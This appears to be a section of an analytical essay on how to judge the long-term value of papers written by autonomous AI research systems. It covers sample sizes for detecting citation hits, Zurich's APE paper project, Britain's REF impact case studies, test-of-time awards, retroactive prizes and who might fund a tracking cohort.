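Suppose that 1% of the matched human papers reach the top 1% of their field for citations, and evaluators want to know whether a system's rate is 2%. They accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of papers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

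where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The number is so large because hits are rare. Even 2,300 papers would contain only about 23 hits at the lower rate and 46 at the higher one.

Evaluators need fewer AI papers if they add more human ones, which already exist. With five human papers for each AI paper, they need about 1,700 AI papers. But papers by one system on the same topic may succeed or fail together. If the groups are equal in size and the papers come in batches of 20, each on one topic, a correlation of 0.05 within each batch raises the requirement by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 4,500.

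Grading papers on a scale requires far fewer of them than counting hits, because every paper contributes information. *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (2025) describes one such measure, which divides a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 12 citations scores 1.5 if that average is 8. A few very high scores can dominate an average, so it is better to compare the scores' logarithms or ranks.

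If the logarithms follow a normal distribution and the system's papers are all better by the same amount, doubling their share in the top 1% takes a shift of 0.273 standard deviations. The number needed is then 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.273², or about 210.

| Outcome | Human papers | System's papers | Papers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 1% | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| In the top 10% | 10% | 15.7% | 540 |
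| Average on a log scale | 0 | 0.273 standard deviations higher | 210 |
| Result replicates | 50% | 35% | 170 |

The first three rows describe the same improvement. The replication row is a different comparison. Its 35% rate for the system is invented, and its 50% is roughly the rate reported in news coverage of SCORE, a large programme that tested published claims in the social sciences. The Center for Open Science collected that coverage.

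The smaller samples can miss a change in how often a system produces rare hits. If it writes more hits and also more duds, its average may not change at all. Spreading the scores 13% more widely around the same average is enough to double the share of papers in the top 1%, and a comparison of averages would not detect it. This could easily happen, since the citation counts of highly novel papers were 15% more spread out than those of ordinary ones. A few hundred papers could give a useful early answer about averages, but detecting a change in rare hits would still take thousands, perhaps pooled from several systems.

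### AI-written papers already released

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tracked the uptake of papers written by autonomous AI systems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reviews early studies of how generative AI affects research output and notes that none measures autonomous agents.

The closest studies are of human scientists who use AI but choose the questions and judge the results themselves. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), papers that used AI were 8.9 percentage points more likely than others to have high citation impact after three years, and 9.6 points more likely after ten. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) compares papers in Nature's family of journals by how much AI their writing appears to involve. Papers above a threshold averaged 2.19 citations in a year, compared with 2.09 for those below it.

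Some automated research is old enough to look back on. King helped build Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s, and Eve, which searched for drugs in the 2010s. King describes Adam as the ancestor of today's AI scientists and Eve as the ancestor of laboratories that choose their own experiments. This is a builder's view of how the machines' designs influenced later systems, and it doesn't show whether biologists still use what Adam discovered.

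The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich has already partly set up a cohort. Its agents write whole economics papers from public data, and the project releases everything, including replication materials and failures. Zampa (2026) reports in *Following the Crowd* that the project had produced 1,000 papers by April 2026. A language model compares these papers in pairs, both with each other and with 41 human papers from top journals. In the resulting ratings, the human papers averaged 1,743 and the AI papers 1,263.

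Zampa also found that AI papers did better in this tournament when they were on topics that economists had already studied heavily. The human papers showed no such pattern, though there were only 41 of them. Either the agents do better work on familiar topics or the judge prefers such topics. Following the papers for five years could help settle this by showing whether economists prefer the same papers as the judge.

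APE would need human papers of the same kind and date for that, because the best work from top journals is not a fair comparison. With five human papers for each AI paper, the 1,000 AI papers would give about a 58% chance of detecting a doubling of the top-1% rate and would be more than enough to compare averages. Under the same assumptions, even the 166 papers by FARS would be enough to compare averages.

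### Impact case studies in Britain

Britain already funds research partly on the basis of its later effects. Its funding bodies assess universities every few years through the Research Excellence Framework (REF). According to Times Higher Education's *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise*, the results determine how about £2 billion a year is allocated. Engagement and impact will count for 25% of the next assessment, according to Ulster University, so roughly £500 million a year may depend on them.

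Universities submit case studies that describe a piece of research and what changed because of it. Under the guidance from REF 2029 (2025), the research can date from 2008 to 2028, but the effects must have occurred between August 2020 and July 2028. A result can receive credit 20 years after publication, but predicted effects don't count. The university must provide outside evidence and show that the effects would have been absent or much smaller without the research. That last test would suit automated research well, since a system may reach a result only months before people would have found it.

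The framework could not serve as a cohort, however. Its impact score excludes effects on later research, which are a large part of long-term scientific value. A department with 25 staff also submits only three case studies, under guidance to choose the strongest, so the panel cannot tell how often the department's work achieves anything.

Partly for that reason, most case studies get high grades. *An analysis of the contributions of the Collaborations for Leadership* reports that 84% received one of the top two grades in 2014 and 88% did in 2021. According to *Research impact*, a review, panel members in 2014 thought the process was fair, but many found the scoring too coarse.

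Good writing may also raise scores. High-scoring case studies from 2014 tended to describe larger and more specific effects than low-scoring ones. But Reichard (2024), who analysed the language of both groups, found too few significant differences to conclude that wording had an undue influence. Universities also write their own case studies, which *An approach to measuring and encouraging research translation and research impact* describes as prone to self-report biases such as selective memory.

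*Measuring scientific impact beyond academia* found almost no correlation between impact scores in the REF and citations, but *Beyond Academia* shows that departments with high scores for research quality also tended to score well on impact. Both findings can be true, because the papers that change medical practice or public policy may not be a good department's most cited ones. A cohort study that counted only citations would miss much of this practical use.

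Case studies are also expensive. Times Higher Education reports that universities spent £141 million on preparing impact statements for 2021, or roughly £20,000 for each of about 7,000 case studies. At that price, one for each of 2,300 AI papers would cost £46 million, so researchers following a cohort could afford them only for a small sample.

### Test-of-time awards and paying afterwards

Conferences look back with less effort, through test-of-time awards. At ICLR (2025), the programme chairs and general chair reviewed the papers from 2015 and chose a winner and a runner-up. The winner introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks (unrelated to King's robot of the same name). NeurIPS (2025) honoured a 2015 paper on detecting objects in images, which had more than 56,700 citations. The Association for Computational Linguistics honours up to four papers a year, two from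 ten years earlier and two from 25 years earlier (*Crystal*, 2026).

These awards provide almost no information about ordinary papers. NeurIPS accepted about 400 papers in 2015 and honoured one. Papers it rejected could not compete, even if they became important elsewhere. The judges can also see which papers are famous. *CausalCite* (2023) compares each of 72 award winners with ten random papers from the same conference and year, and finds a correlation of 0.49 between winning and citations. But the winners aren't always the most cited papers of their year, as *Go Wide, Go Deep* (2019) notes, so the judges evidently consider other things too. A cohort study could adapt this method by asking experts to judge a random sample after five years, without showing them the citation counts.

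Retroactive funding goes further and pays for results once their value is visible. Supporters argue that it is easier to agree on what has been useful than on what will be. Optimism, a cryptocurrency project, has used it to reward open-source software since 2021. *Announcing the 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize* (NeurIPS, 2025) describes a small example in science, a $10,000 prize for a paper from the past ten years that has contributed to theories of the brain.

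Such a prize would have to be much larger to change what developers do. If a paper costs $1,120 and 1% of papers become hits, a developer breaks even at $112,000 per hit. If the developer has to wait five years for the prize and wants a 10% annual return, it needs about $180,000. Researchers without savings couldn't wait that long, so they would need an investor to pay for the work in exchange for part of the prize.

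Paying only for successful papers also rewards volume. A developer that releases twice as many papers of the same quality can expect twice as many prizes, while everyone else has more papers to sort through. A funder could avoid this by basing the payment on the average across everything the developer registered, so weak papers would reduce the payment.

### Whether the answer comes too late

A cohort that starts in 2026 will produce its main result in 2031, when probably nobody will be running the systems in it. Lu and colleagues found that better underlying models significantly improve the papers that The AI Scientist writes, so the system would be very different after a few model releases even if its developers never changed the rest of the design. The questions, the tools and perhaps most of the researchers may also have changed by 2031. If progress speeds up, a result that takes five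 years could be useless to anyone who has to make a decision.

For choosing between systems, the objection is right. A laboratory that has to pick one this month needs benchmarks, transfer tests and forecasts.

Evaluators can still use a cohort to learn which of those early measures to trust, by recording every paper's benchmark gain, reviewer scores and predicted citations at release and later checking which ones predicted lasting use. Distinguishing a measure that has a 0.3 correlation with lasting use from one that has a 0.2 correlation takes about 1,400 papers per measure if the two are applied to separate sets, and usually fewer if they are applied to the same papers. Any particular LLM judge from 2026 will be obsolete by then too, but some findings should still be useful, such as whether reviewers forecast better when they see the code, or whether gains that transfer to larger models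 stay in use longer.

Evaluators can also learn something before 2031. Suppose the code from each of 100 older human papers was reused at least ten times in the first year, and people were still using the code from 30 of them after three years. Evaluators would first give AI papers with the same early reuse a 30% chance of still being in use after three years. Suppose they then find in 2029 that people still use the code from only 30 of 200 such papers in the 2026 cohort, or 15%. Giving all 300 papers equal weight lowers the forecast to 20%, and using only the AI papers lowers it to 15%. Either way, evaluators can immediately correct the forecasts for the 2027 and 2028 cohorts.

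If developers start training their systems to attract early reuse, the correction from the 2026 cohort will be out of date. Starting a new cohort every year would reveal this, but only after a delay.

Faster research may also shorten the wait. King expects AI to speed up science, and scientists already adopt and abandon language models much sooner than they did a few years ago. If AI systems can test and extend a new method within weeks, uptake that now takes three years might take a few months. Evaluators could allow for this by measuring uptake after a set amount of later research, such as the next 10,000 papers in the field, as well as after a set number of years.

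That would help most in computing and mathematics. Clinical trials still need time for patients to recover or fall ill, and organisations take time to change how they work. Even in computing, methods that are adopted faster may also be abandoned sooner. If most of the 2026 papers are obsolete by 2028, following the cohort will at least show this, which no score from 2026 could have done.

### Who would pay

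Developers have little reason to fund these long-term studies. The results would arrive after they had replaced the system, so good results would do little for sales and bad ones could still embarrass them. They would also have to reveal their failures, and competitors would benefit equally from learning which early measures work. Suppose following a cohort costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of eight developers. It is worth $24 million to them together, but none of them would pay for it alone.

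They could share the cost, but an independent body would still have to run the register and choose the replicators. Public funders are the more obvious source of money, since they need to know which automated research to support and have funded similar work before. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded SCORE from 2019 to 2022. The Center for Open Science reports that more than 1,000 researchers contributed to SCORE's tests of claims from 62 journals.

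The REF gives a rough idea of what assessment costs a funder might accept. UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published* puts the total cost of the 2021 exercise at £471 million, or 3 to 4% of the funding that depended on it. The equivalent for competitive project grants is about 12%. A funder that spent $500 million on automated research could run a sizeable cohort for 3% of that, or $15 million. At FARS's prices, 2,300 papers would cost about $2.6 million, leaving most of the $15 million for replication and expert review.

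A funder could also make registration a condition of its grants, including grants of computing time. Storing papers, logs and scores costs little, and the decision to pay for replications can wait a year or two. But if a developer deletes its failed runs in 2026, nobody can add them to the register later.
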